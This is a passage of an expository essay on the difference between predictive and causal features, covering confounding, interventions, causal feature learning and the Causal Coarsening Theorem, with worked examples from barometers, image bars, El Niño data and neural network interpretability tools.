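# Causal versus predictive features: why a representation that predicts well may not isolate the causes of a system's behaviour

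## Predicting, intervening, and two meanings of "cause" in a trained network

A feature of a system is a quantity computed from its inputs or internal state. It is predictive if it helps an observer forecast what the system will do, and causal if changing it, with the rest held fixed, changes what the system does. Many features are both, but some predict behaviour very well without affecting it, and others affect behaviour while carrying little or no information about it. Statisticians and philosophers of science have long been concerned with this difference, and it now matters in practice for interpretability research, the part of machine learning that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from what goes on inside it. Researchers can often find a pattern of internal numbers that forecasts, say, a refusal, but they need separate evidence to show that the pattern produces the refusal.

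### Seeing and setting

The standard example is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the column of mercury and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. A fall in the mercury is therefore a good reason to expect a storm, unless someone has forced it down by hand.

Two probabilities capture this. P(T | X = x) is the probability of T in the cases where X happens to equal x. P(T | do(X = x)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of T when something outside the system sets X to x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains why they differ. An observed value carries information about whatever normally causes it, and about the other effects of those causes. An intervention overrides the normal causes, so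 we can no longer infer anything about them from the value. In a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, an intervention on X deletes only the arrows pointing into X.

Some invented figures make the gap concrete. Suppose pressure is low on 20 days in 100. Storms follow on 70% of low-pressure days and 5% of the rest, and the barometer reads low on 95% of low-pressure days and 5% of the rest. It then reads low on 23 days, 19 of which really have low pressure, so

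P(storm | reads low) = (19 × 0.70 + 4 × 0.05) / 23 ≈ 0.59.

On the other 77 days the same sum gives about 0.06. The reading separates stormy days from calm ones by a factor of ten. Now let someone fix the needle at "low" every day. Pressure is still low on 20 days in 100, and

P(storm | do(reads low)) = 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.18,

which is also the answer for do(reads high). The general rule behind the calculation is short. With A for pressure, M for the mercury and S for the storm, the joint probability factors as P(A) × P(M | A) × P(S | A). An intervention on M replaces the middle factor with 1 for the chosen value and touches nothing else.

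Here pressure is a confounder, a variable that influences both the feature and the behaviour. The barometer reading is a spurious correlate, a feature that predicts the behaviour only through a confounder. Once we know the pressure, the reading adds nothing to the forecast, a relation the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called "screening off". Testing for this relation can help identify spurious correlates without intervening, but it requires a measurement of the confounder. A genuine cause can also fail the test, because a variable that lies between a cause and its effect can screen the cause off too. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, then among people with equal tar, smoking makes no further difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply the same pattern of dependence,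 so observation can't distinguish them without extra assumptions, such as a known time order. Setting X distinguishes the first chain from the other two structures, because Z responds only in that chain.

### Four ways prediction and effect come apart

In the barometer case, a common cause produces the misleading correlation, and ordinary business data often have the same structure. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, simulates a company trying to predict which subscribers will renew. The model trained on the simulated records gives customers who report more bugs a higher predicted chance of renewing. The confounder is how much a customer needs the product. Customers who need it more use it more, run into more bugs, report them, and renew anyway. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and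 encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely. A finance department can still use bug reports to forecast revenue, but an engineering department that added bugs to raise renewals would lose customers.

A feature can also predict a behaviour because the behaviour produces it. Wet umbrellas in a hallway are excellent evidence of rain because rain wets them, but soaking them won't make it rain. Correlation alone doesn't show the direction of causation, because C raises the probability of E exactly when E raises the probability of C. Time order usually settles the direction, but applying it to a language model takes some care, because the model writes its answer one piece at a time and reads back what it has already written. Internal numbers recorded after the opening words of a refusal will predict "refusal" almost perfectly because the refusal is already under way.

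A feature can also predict well because it is a redundant copy of the real causes, without affecting the outcome. In the subscriber simulation, the company's advertising spend on each customer depends on how much the customer uses the product and how recently it had an upgrade, both of which drive renewal. Advertising has a coefficient of zero in the formula for renewal. It is nonetheless one of the best single predictors because it combines information from two real causes in one number, so a training method that favours simple models will rely on it. On a causal graph this is another common cause, as with the bug reports. Here, however, the real causes are in the same table as the copy, so an analyst can adjust for them. When Dillon and colleagues do so, the apparent effect of advertising disappears.

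In the last case, conversely, observation misses a cause or even reverses its apparent effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which smokers mostly live in the country and city pollution causes more lung cancer than smoking does. In a version with invented numbers, half the population smokes, four-fifths of smokers live in the country, and four-fifths of non-smokers live in the city.

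| Rate of lung cancer | Smokers | Non-smokers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the country | 3% | 1% |
| In the city | 12% | 10% |
| Whole population, as observed | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| Whole population, if smoking were set from outside | 7.5% | 5.5% |

Smoking adds two percentage points of risk wherever a person lives, but smokers as a group get less cancer. If the imbalance in where the two groups live were milder, with 11 in 18 smokers and 7 in 18 non-smokers in the country, both groups would have a 6.5% risk. Knowing only whether someone smokes would then not help an insurer predict their risk, but an intervention that made a person smoke would still raise that person's risk by two points.

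Even without a confounder, a cause can also fail to predict its effect if it acts along two routes that cancel. For example, a gene may code for a protein while suppressing a second gene that codes for the same protein, so that the first gene's activity makes no difference to whether the protein is present. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that such cancellations don't occur, which is called the faithfulness condition. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved that in linear models the parameter values that violate this condition have measure zero, which means that parameters drawn at random would almost never cancel exactly. Nancy Cartwright and Holly Andersen reply that violations are widespread. The theorem gives only limited support for assuming faithfulness, because neither evolution nor the training of a network draws parameters at random, and with limited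 data a near-cancellation looks the same as an exact one.

### Cause in the world and cause in the model

So far T has been something in the world, such as a storm, a renewal or a tumour. With a trained network, T could be either of two things, and a feature can be a cause of one but not the other.

Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, use the example of a network that learns to label photographs of animals. People often photograph dogs on lawns, so grass predicts the label "dog". In their terms, a representation that captures the dog's face is non-spurious because the face is enough to determine the label, while one that captures grass is spurious because grass can't determine the label, however strong the correlation. This claim is about the human annotators who labelled the pictures. If the lawn were replaced with sand, they would still label the animal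 a dog.

Now let T be the classifier's own answer, and suppose training has left it with a rule that amounts to "grass, therefore dog". Replacing the lawn with sand changes the answer, and the classifier labels a cat on the lawn as a dog. Grass is a spurious correlate of dogs, but it is a cause of this classifier's output. The claims "the model uses grass" and "grass is only a correlation" are therefore both true, since only the first is about the classifier's output.

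A feature can also be a cause in the world but not in the model, as the dog's face is for this same classifier. Pasting a dog onto a picture of sand leaves the classifier's answer at "not a dog". But in ordinary photographs the face *predicts* the answer, because faces and lawns appear together. A researcher who only compared pictures with answers could easily conclude that the classifier recognises faces.

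The same distinction applies to the subscriber model. Raising the advertising figure in its input raises the predicted chance of renewal, but raising the company's real advertising budget doesn't change renewals. Dillon and colleagues examine the model with SHAP, a tool that divides a prediction among the input features. The results are useful for checking the model, but a manager would be wrong to take them as advice about the business because, in their words, "making correlations transparent does not make them causal".

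Which meaning matters depends on what one wants to do. A doctor choosing a treatment needs causes in the world. Interpretability researchers mostly study causes in the model, and they have an advantage that epidemiologists lack, because they can set any input or internal number of a network to any value and run it again. But confounding also occurs inside the network. Everything computed there depends on the same input, so the input is a common cause, as atmospheric pressure is of barometer readings and storms. One internal quantity may track the grass and another the dog's face. On ordinary photographs both will correlate with the network's answer, whether or not the later computation uses both.

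Setting a feature is also somewhat ambiguous. One can turn off "dog's face" by erasing the dog or by turning its head away, and Wang and Jordan point out that a feature computed from pixels can't change unless the pixels do. They therefore define an intervention on the feature as a probabilistic choice among the pixel changes that would produce it. Causal feature learning instead starts from whole inputs and groups them in two ways, by P(T | input) and by P(T | do(input)). In *Causal Macro Variables*, Eberhardt calls the first grouping an observational partition and the second a causal partition.

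### The tools for looking inside

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure among a network's internal numbers whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. This definition requires both properties, but the common tools mostly provide evidence for one or the other.

An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, researchers most often study activations in the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Because layers add to this total rather than replacing it, information from an early layer can remain there long after the last layer that uses it.

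A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the property is decodable, meaning that the activations contain information about it, whether or not the network uses that information. The probe learns from labelled examples, and the network's later layers play no part in its training. It therefore reads the activations roughly as a weather forecaster reads a barometer, which helps predict the weather without causing it.

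A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is an SAE feature, and researchers usually name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The standard training objective measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations and how few directions it uses, but not how those directions affect the model's output.

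The remaining tools set values instead of reading them. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another and measures the change in output. For example, the activation might come from a run on a photograph with grass and be copied into a run on a photograph without it. If the output moves towards "dog", the copied activation carries something the rest of the network uses.

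In an ablation, a researcher removes a component or feature from the activations and measures how the behaviour changes. The researcher may replace the component's activations with zeros or with their average, or subtract only the part of the activation along one direction. An unchanged output does not prove that the network did not use the removed part, since a second copy may have had the same effect.

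Steering pushes the output in a chosen direction by replacing an activation h with h + αv, where v is a vector and α is the strength of the push. Researchers often set v to the average activation on examples of one behaviour minus the average on examples of another, but they can also use the weights of a linear probe. In both cases they pick v by observation and then use it to intervene, and this is where it is easiest to mistake a predictive feature for a causal one. Any of these interventions may also be unreliable, because a push strong enough to change the output may move the network into states that no ordinary input produces.

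## Causal feature learning: sorting inputs by what they predict and by what they change

We have to define a feature before we can test whether it causes a behaviour, but raw data such as pixels or activations aren't already divided into features. Causal feature learning is a theory of how to construct causal features from such data. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt developed it in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) for images that influence a behaviour T, such as whether a neuron fires or whether a person reports seeing the digit 7.

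### From pixels to macro-variables

The pixels are micro-variables. A macro-variable is a coarse variable computed from many of them, such as "contains a horizontal bar". The pixels constitute the bar rather than cause it, as atoms constitute a table, and nobody can add a bar without changing pixels. A macro-variable sorts the images into groups, one for each of its values. This sorting is called a partition, and choosing a macro-variable means choosing which images to treat as the same.

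Some choices of variable make causal questions unanswerable. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, gives the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. A diet that lowers the total could help or harm, depending on which kind it lowers, so experiments that adjust only the total can give inconsistent results. Eberhardt points out that if LDL and HDL had the same effect, it would be fine to treat the total as a cause. This suggests that a causal variable should group two states together if, and only if, setting either one has the same effect on T.

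To apply the rule to images, Chalupka and colleagues assume that hidden variables, H for short, produce the image I, and that some of them may also influence T directly. They also assume that T comes after the image and that the image doesn't depict it, so T can't be a cause of anything in the picture. Each image i then has two probabilities:

P(T | I = i) = Σ P(T | i, h) × P(h | i), summed over the hidden states h

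P(T | do(I = i)) = Σ P(T | i, h) × P(h), summed over the hidden states h

The sums differ only in the weight they give each hidden state. An observer uses P(h | i), because the image is evidence about the hidden state, while an experimenter uses P(h). Chalupka and colleagues write man(I = i) for the experimenter's change to the pixels and reserve "do" for macro-variables, but the formula is the usual one for an intervention.

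Grouping images by the first probability gives the observational partition, and grouping them by the second gives the causal partition. The observational construction is borrowed from computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction. Chalupka and colleagues define two macro-variables from these partitions. The visual cause, C, has one value for each causal class. The spurious correlate, S, labels the observational classes within each causal class, so it records whatever helps to predict T without affecting T.

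### Two bars and a hidden coin

An example with black-and-white pictures shows how the definitions work. The set-up comes from Chalupka and colleagues, but the probabilities are illustrative. The hidden variable has more influence here than the visible cause, whereas in the original example it has less.

Two fair coins, H1 and H2, determine each picture. If H1 = 1, the picture contains a vertical bar at a random position, and if H2 = 1, it contains a horizontal bar. T is the firing of a neuron. The horizontal bar contributes to it, and so does H1, by a route that doesn't pass through the picture:

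P(T = 1) = 1/3 (if the picture has a horizontal bar) + 2/3 (if H1 = 1).

In naturally occurring pictures, a vertical bar always means that H1 = 1, but when an experimenter draws the picture, H1 is still 1 half the time, whatever the picture contains.

| Picture contains | P(T = 1) when observed | P(T = 1) when set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bar | 0 | 1/3 |
| Horizontal bar only | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Vertical bar only | 2/3 | 1/3 |
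| Both bars | 1 | 2/3 |

There are four observational classes but only two causal classes. C is the presence of a horizontal bar, and S is the presence of a vertical one. Averaging over the other bar, seeing a vertical bar raises the probability of firing from 1/6 to 5/6, while seeing a horizontal bar raises it only from 1/3 to 2/3. Drawing a vertical bar has no effect on firing, because it doesn't turn the coin over, but drawing a horizontal bar still raises the probability from 1/3 to 2/3.

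The classifier that guesses T most accurately from the picture guesses "fires" whenever the observed probability is above one half, which is exactly when there is a vertical bar. This rule is right 5/6 of the time, and no other rule based on the picture is more accurate. A rule based on the horizontal bar alone is right only 2/3 of the time. So the most accurate classifier can ignore the horizontal bar, the only thing in the picture that affects the neuron. If an experimenter then chose the pictures at random, without regard to the coin, the vertical-bar rule's accuracy would fall to 1/2, no better than guessing, while the horizontal-bar rule's accuracy would stay at 2/3.

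In the table, the probability under intervention alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 as the observed probability rises from 0 to 1. The exact observed probability is enough to tell whether a picture has a horizontal bar, but no single cut-off separates the pictures with a bar from those without. A picture with a higher observed probability than another may well have a weaker effect.

Chalupka and colleagues prove that if each observational class lies inside a single causal class, C and S together contain all the information about T that the image does, so P(T | I) = P(T | C, S). They also prove that any other variable that predicts T as well as the full image has at least as much Shannon entropy, the average information in a variable's value, as C and S together. In the example, C and S together take two bits, one for each bar, and omit the positions of the bars and any other marks on the picture.

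Only C matters for interventions. Chalupka and colleagues define do(C = c) as changing the picture so that C takes the value c and S stays the same. This can be difficult because C and S may depend on the same pixels, for instance if C is the average brightness and S is the presence of some shape. Sometimes no available picture has both the desired value of C and the old value of S, so the intervention is impossible.

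One can also reach the same macro-variable by compressing the input. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) adapts the information bottleneck, a method that shortens a description while keeping what is relevant to some outcome. In its full-control setting, the paper proves that an optimal encoding gives each causal class its own value, as long as the encoding has at least as many values as there are classes.

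### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the bars example, merging observational classes gives the causal classes. "No bar" and "vertical bar only" merge into one causal class, and the two kinds of picture with a horizontal bar merge into the other. A partition made by merging the groups of another partition is called a coarsening of it. According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one.

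Chalupka and colleagues first stated the result for all distributions that share a given observational partition. The philosopher Jiji Zhang found an error in this version, and Chalupka's thesis proves a corrected one. It concerns three discrete variables, the image I, the behaviour T and a hidden state H. H may influence both I and T, I may influence T, and T influences neither. H must include all the confounding between image and behaviour. Chalupka fixes the causal partition and also a confounding partition, which groups images that are equally probable in every hidden state. Among all the joint distributions with these two partitions, those whose causal partition is *not* a coarsening of the observational partition have zero volume (Lebesgue measure).

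The proof resembles the one for faithfulness, the assumption that causal influences don't cancel. Chalupka holds P(T | H, I) and P(I | H) fixed and lets P(H) vary. For two images i and j that have different effects under intervention, the theorem fails only if P(T | i) = P(T | j), which is a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the hidden states. A polynomial equation that doesn't hold everywhere holds only on a set of measure zero, so Chalupka only has to find one choice of P(H) for which the equation doesn't hold.

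We can most easily see why such a choice exists when every image can occur in every hidden state. As the probability of a single state h approaches 1, the observed probabilities for the two images approach P(T | i, h) and P(T | j, h). If the images had the same observed probabilities for every choice of P(H), they would also have the same probabilities in every hidden state, and so would have the same effect under intervention after all. There are only finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have measure zero. Integrating over the quantities held fixed extends the result to the whole family of distributions.

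Why images share an observational class determines how reassuring "almost always" is. Two pictures with a horizontal bar at different heights share one because they are equally probable in each hidden state and have the same effect in each. But images can also share a class by coincidence, when different quantities add up to the same total. If the horizontal bar and the coin each contributed 1/2 in the example, a picture with only a horizontal bar and a picture with only a vertical bar would both have an observed probability of 1/2, but under intervention their probabilities would be 3/4 and 1/4.

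Chalupka assumes that such coincidences don't happen, but concedes in the thesis that standard measure theory doesn't support treating them differently from genuine likeness, because exact equality between two parameters is itself an event of measure zero. Chalupka distinguishes the two by assuming in advance that macro-variables exist in nature, so that we should expect many micro-states to have exactly the same effect. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, add that a measure-zero result is significant only if one accepts Lebesgue measure as the right distribution over possible distributions. The theorem about faithfulness has the same limitation.

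### One test per observational class

If the theorem applies, it greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. A predictor is complete if it outputs the exact value of P(T | I = i) for every image. Two images with the same output almost always have the same causal effect, so a complete predictor captures every causal distinction, but it also separates some images that have the same effect. A few experiments can identify which distinctions are causal, which observation alone can't do.

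Chalupka and colleagues turn this into a procedure, their Algorithm 1:

1. Group the images by P(T | I), using observational data.
2. Pick one image from each group.
3. Set that image repeatedly and estimate P(T | do(I = i)) from the responses.
4. Give every other image in the group the same causal label.
5. Train a network on these labels, so that it can estimate the effect of new images.

A picture of ten by ten black or white pixels has about 10^30 possible states, far too many to test one by one. In the bars example, four tests are enough, one for each class. They give probabilities of 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and the experimenter merges the classes with equal probabilities. The experimenter must still repeat each test enough times to estimate its probability, which may be expensive if T is the response of a patient or a neuron. In principle the procedure also applies to the internal states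 of a neural network, where repeating a test only requires running the network again.

### Where the procedure fails

A classifier trained for accuracy is usually not a complete predictor. The vertical-bar rule, for example, has only two outputs, and each covers pictures with different effects. Suppose an experimenter used these outputs as the observational classes and tested one picture from each. If the picture without a vertical bar were blank, the experimenter would label its whole group 1/3, although half the pictures in that group contain a horizontal bar and have an effect of 2/3. Half the labels in the other group would also be wrong.

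Outputting probabilities instead of guesses doesn't necessarily solve this. A predictor that outputs 5/6 for every picture with a vertical bar and 1/6 for every other picture is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies, but it still misses the cause. A training objective that scores the probabilities does somewhat favor using the horizontal bar as well. Using both bars lowers the average log loss, a standard penalty for poor probabilities, from 0.65 to 0.46 bits per picture, although it doesn't change the accuracy.

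The classifier that mistakes grass for a dog is incomplete in a slightly different way. It relies on the grass because it hasn't fully learned how the label depends on the picture. Chalupka and colleagues count standard labelled image collections as causal data, because annotators assign the labels in what amounts to an experiment. They respond to the picture, and no hidden variable affects the label except through the picture. The observational and causal partitions therefore coincide, and a complete predictor of the labels would ignore the grass. In the bars example, by contrast, the vertical bar remains useful however good the predictor becomes, because it carries information about the coin that nothing else in the picture does.

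Even a complete predictor can miss a cause if a confounder cancels it exactly, as when smokers and non-smokers had the same cancer risk because more of the smokers lived in the country. Suppose that a drug raises the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points, and that having a mild form of the illness raises it by 50. Let I = 1 for patients who take the drug and H = 1 for mild cases:

P(T = 1 | I, H) = 0.2 + 0.3 I + 0.5 H.

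Half the patients take the drug, but doctors give it mostly to severe cases, so only 20% of treated patients have the mild form, against 80% of untreated patients. Recovery rates are then

treated: 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

untreated: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

An observer finds a single class and would run a single test. But if a trial assigned the drug at random, half of each group would have the mild form, and the recovery rates would be 0.75 and 0.45. The cancellation requires the invented percentages to match exactly, so the case has measure zero. It needn't be rare in practice, though, because a hospital that allocated a scarce drug to equalise recovery rates would produce it.

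With limited data, a near-cancellation causes almost the same trouble as an exact one, even though it isn't an exception to the theorem. If the share of mild cases among treated patients changes from 20% to 22%, the observed recovery rates become 0.61 and 0.60, which put the two groups in different classes, as the theorem leads one to expect. An observer would need about 19,000 patients in each group before this gap reached two standard errors. In a randomised trial, the gap would be 30 points and about 20 patients in each group would be enough. A clustering algorithm that merges classes with similar probabilities would almost certainly merge these two, and the one-test procedure would then give both the same causal label.

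Chalupka and colleagues show in an appendix that C can also contain merely predictive information, so the split into C and S doesn't always separate it from the causal information. Their example is an image that can only be all black or all white, with a hidden variable that influences both the image and T. We can see the same problem in the drug example if we reverse the doctors' habits, so that 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients have the mild form. The observed recovery rates are then 0.9 and 0.3, while the rates under intervention are still 0.75 and 0.45. Both partitions have the same two classes. C is whether the patient took the drug, and S is constant because there is nothing left to distinguish within a causal class. Yet half of the 60-point difference in observed recovery rates comes from the confounder. Even after we identify the right feature, we still have to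 estimate the probabilities under intervention to learn how large its effect is.

### Learning to change the cause

In their GRATING experiment, Chalupka and colleagues tested their method on simulated pictures of bars. Each picture contained at most one bar of each kind, plus random noise in about 3% of the pixels. They used the one-test-per-class shortcut to obtain causal labels, then trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to predict those labels.

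They then used the network for a harder task than labelling pictures, which was to build a manipulator function. This function takes a picture and a desired causal class and returns the most similar picture in that class. If the network has learned C, changing a picture until the network's output flips should also change the behaviour. The researchers searched for pictures altered in this way, checked each one against the true simulated effect, added the results to the training data, and retrained the network.

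At the first iteration, almost 40% of the altered pictures failed to have the intended effect, but after twenty iterations only about 6% failed. The manipulator had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar while leaving the vertical bar and the other irrelevant pixels mostly alone. The early failures occurred even though the network had already trained on causal labels. Those labels covered only pictures that the simulation had produced, and the search could reach pictures unlike any of them, where the network's output flipped but no bar had appeared or disappeared. Chalupka and colleagues compare these failures to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a classifier. Testing the network's proposed interventions and training on the results reduced the failures.

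A second experiment replaced the simulated behaviour with human judgement. The researchers trained ten networks, one for each handwritten digit, to turn images of that digit into something else and images of other digits into that digit. In each round, they showed 10,000 altered images to 200 online annotators, with five annotators per image. Over successive rounds, the networks removed more of the original digit's strokes and added more of the target's. Both experiments show that the method can work on simple images, but neither was an attempt to build a competitive vision system. In GRATING, the researchers also knew the true cause because they had built it in.

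### El Niño from wind and temperature maps

In the work described so far, someone chose T in advance. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extended the theory to cases where the effect also consists of many measurements. The extended theory groups inputs that have the same effect on every output, and outputs that are as likely as one another under every input. In a simulation with 100 neurons, a horizontal bar usually produced a pulse of activity in half of the neurons, and a vertical bar usually produced a rhythm in the same half. The other neurons produced a separate rhythm half the time, regardless of the image. Sorting the recordings by appearance would have split every true class in two because of this irrelevant rhythm. The algorithm, which compares probabilities, recovered the four correct classes from experimental data.

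In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) applied the method to real data. El Niño is a recurring warming of the eastern Pacific, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. The researchers used 13,140 maps of east–west wind over the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014, each paired with a map of sea surface temperature. They gave the algorithm no information about when either event had occurred.

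Estimating a full probability distribution over temperature maps is very difficult, so they used a shortcut. A neural network learned to predict the average temperature map from each wind map, and a clustering algorithm grouped wind maps with similar predictions. The researchers then grouped the temperature maps by how typical each one was of every wind class. Different distributions can have the same average, so the shortcut may merge wind patterns that a complete predictor would separate. They asked for four states on each side and obtained these probabilities:

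| Wind state | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easterly along the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly along the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The researchers named the temperature states afterwards, then checked the names against standard definitions. Climate scientists define El Niño by a temperature at least 0.5°C above normal in a particular region of the Pacific. About 75% of the maps in the "El Niño" state met this threshold, and about 85% of those in the "La Niña" state met the corresponding cold threshold. When the researchers shuffled the data so that winds no longer matched temperatures, all four wind states gave nearly the same probabilities, and neither event stood out. Ordinary clustering of the maps by appearance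 never detected the events more precisely than causal feature learning, even with 16 clusters. The states therefore seem to reflect a real relationship between wind and temperature.

These data can't show whether the relationship is causal, because nobody set the winds. The table contains observed probabilities, and the wind states are observational classes. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that even the direction is uncertain, because winds change sea temperatures, and sea temperatures change air pressure and hence the winds. The Causal Coarsening Theorem doesn't cover systems with such feedback. They nevertheless suggest that the theorem guarantees that wind maps in the same state have the same effect, but it can guarantee this only if it extends to systems with feedback. They hope that someone will prove such an extension, and they propose using climate models to test whether a switch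 from one wind state to another makes El Niño more likely.

The number of maps also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each map is a weekly average, and the weeks overlap, so neighbouring maps share most of their data. El Niño returns every three to seven years, so 36 years contain perhaps a dozen events at most.

### Exact classes and practical purposes

Real measurements rarely give exactly equal probabilities, so anyone who applies the theory must decide which differences to ignore. Kinney and Watson argue that probabilities alone can't settle this. They imagine a study of smoking and age at death in which the chance of dying before 50 is 2.6% for people who smoke one particular brand, 2.4% for people who smoke other brands and 0.1% for non-smokers. By the strict definition, the two groups of smokers belong to different causal classes, although for most purposes a single class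 of smokers would be enough.

The effect side of the same example has the opposite problem. In each of the three groups, the chance of dying at 90 or later happens to equal the chance of dying before 50. Strict causal feature learning would therefore merge the two outcomes into one category, "dies before 50 or after 90", which few people would find useful.

Kinney and Watson propose adding a utility function, which assigns a value to each combination of cause and effect. Their method separates outcomes that someone values differently, and groups interventions by whether they achieve the highest expected utility. With the utilities in their example, not smoking is best, so all the brands fall into one class. When they reanalysed the El Niño data for an agent who strongly prefers sea temperatures near 26°C, the only wind pattern that stood out was an extreme form of the westerly one.

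This solves the problem of trivial differences, but the cause variable always ends up with only two values, "best" and "not best". A person who can't choose the best option learns nothing about which of the others is least bad, however much they differ. Kinney and Watson consider another objection, that their algorithm merely reflects the agent's interests. They reply that scientific discovery always has a goal. One can accept that goals determine which differences are worth recording and still hold that the differences exist regardless of those goals. In the smoking example, the brands have slightly different effects whatever anyone wants, and the utility function only determines whether the difference is worth recording.

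Continuous data make the choice unavoidable. If income can take any value, every person may have a slightly different distribution of outcomes, and the exact partition may put each person in a separate class. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, divide a continuous outcome into intervals and compare the probability of landing in each. They prove that the Causal Coarsening Theorem still holds for the resulting partitions. The choice of intervals affects the result, because two inputs count as the same if their outcome distributions differ only within intervals. They also prove that there are partitions whose members behave approximately alike on average, but that proof uses observed probabilities, so it doesn't show that the members have similar effects under intervention.

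Huang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which 3,347 people received a free subscription to the liberal *Washington Post*, the conservative *Washington Times*, or neither. The original analysis adjusted for age, voting history and other characteristics, and estimated that both papers moved readers slightly in a liberal direction. When they replaced these characteristics with a few clusters, they estimated that each paper moved readers towards its own side. The original effects weren't statistically significant, so the change of sign may be noise.

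Their other main dataset comes from a job-training programme that assigned places at random. The algorithm grouped people by age, education, whether they received training, and how their earnings changed. Many trained and untrained participants under about 20 fell into the same cluster, while trained and untrained older participants separated more clearly. Huang and colleagues infer that training helped younger participants less, and an ordinary regression also found larger gains among older participants. They stress that this inference requires random assignment. Without it, young people with better earning prospects might have tended to avoid the programme, and trained and untrained young people could then have had similar earnings even if the training worked. Because the programme randomised only the training, the clusters can support a claim about the effect of training at different ages,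 but not about the effect of age itself on earnings.

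## Causal states and causal decoupling: measures of prediction with causal names

Causal feature learning groups the same inputs twice, once by what they predict and once by what they change. Two other theories define their terms by prediction alone but give them causal names. Computational mechanics, from which Chalupka and colleagues borrowed their observational partition, calls its groups "causal states". A more recent theory of emergence uses the terms "downward causation" and "causal decoupling". Both theories can support claims about interventions, but only with assumptions that the data don't supply.

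### Histories with the same future

Computational mechanics deals with processes that unfold in time. It puts two histories, h and h′, in the same group if they imply the same probability distribution over futures:

P(future | h) = P(future | h′).

Shalizi's *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016) gives some simple cases. If successive observations are independent, like tosses of a coin, all histories fall into one group, because none of them helps predict the future. A process that repeats every p steps has p groups, one for each phase.

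These groups predict as well as the full history does, because all the histories in a group have the same future distribution. They are also the coarsest groups that do. A grouping that merged two histories with different future distributions would have to give both the same forecast, so it would lose information. Any grouping that predicts as well as the full history must therefore be either this one or a finer one whose extra detail doesn't improve prediction.

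A forecaster can also forget everything except the current group. Suppose histories h and h′ are in the same group and the same observation a follows each. For any later event F, the probability of "a, then F" is the same after both histories, and so is the probability of a. Dividing the first probability by the second shows that F is equally likely after the two extended histories, so they also share a group. Given the current group, the future is therefore independent of the past, even if the original observations depend on the distant past.

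Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, use this construction to explain why physicists describe a gas by its energy rather than its molecules. They calculate that the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon carries 33.3 bits of information, of which 28.9 (87%) help to predict the energy a millisecond later. The exact state of the molecules carries about 2 × 10^19 times as much information, but only half of it is useful for prediction, even a nanosecond ahead. Shalizi and Moore say that a coarse description "emerges" from a finer one when it can be predicted more efficiently, meaning that a larger share of its information is useful for prediction.

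### What a predictive state needs before it is causal

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the term "causal states" in 1989. Shalizi calls them "predictive states" because the construction is about "selecting sub-ensembles of naturally-occurring trajectories, not making certain trajectories happen". Shalizi and Moore think screening off partly justifies the older name, since it has long been recognised as essential to causation. But it can't fully justify the name, because a variable can screen off a genuine cause as well as a spurious correlate.

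Shalizi describes assumptions under which predictive states have a causal interpretation. The system has a microscopic state that determines how it evolves, and the observer sees only a coarse function of that state. The law of evolution must also still hold when someone forces the system into a different microscopic state. The predictive states then correspond to regions in the space of microscopic states. Pushing the system from one region into another changes the distribution of future observations, while a push within a region does not, though it may change something else. The causal content comes entirely from the assumption about microscopic states. Given that assumption, one can infer from the observed histories which microscopic differences affect the distribution of future observations.

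### Wholes that predict more than their parts

The theory of emergence comes from *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020). It concerns a system of parts X¹, …, Xⁿ, measured repeatedly, and a feature V computed from them, such as the centre of mass of a flock. V is supervenient, meaning that it adds no information about the future once the state of every part at time t is known. V may still predict better than any part does *separately*, and the theory measures this.

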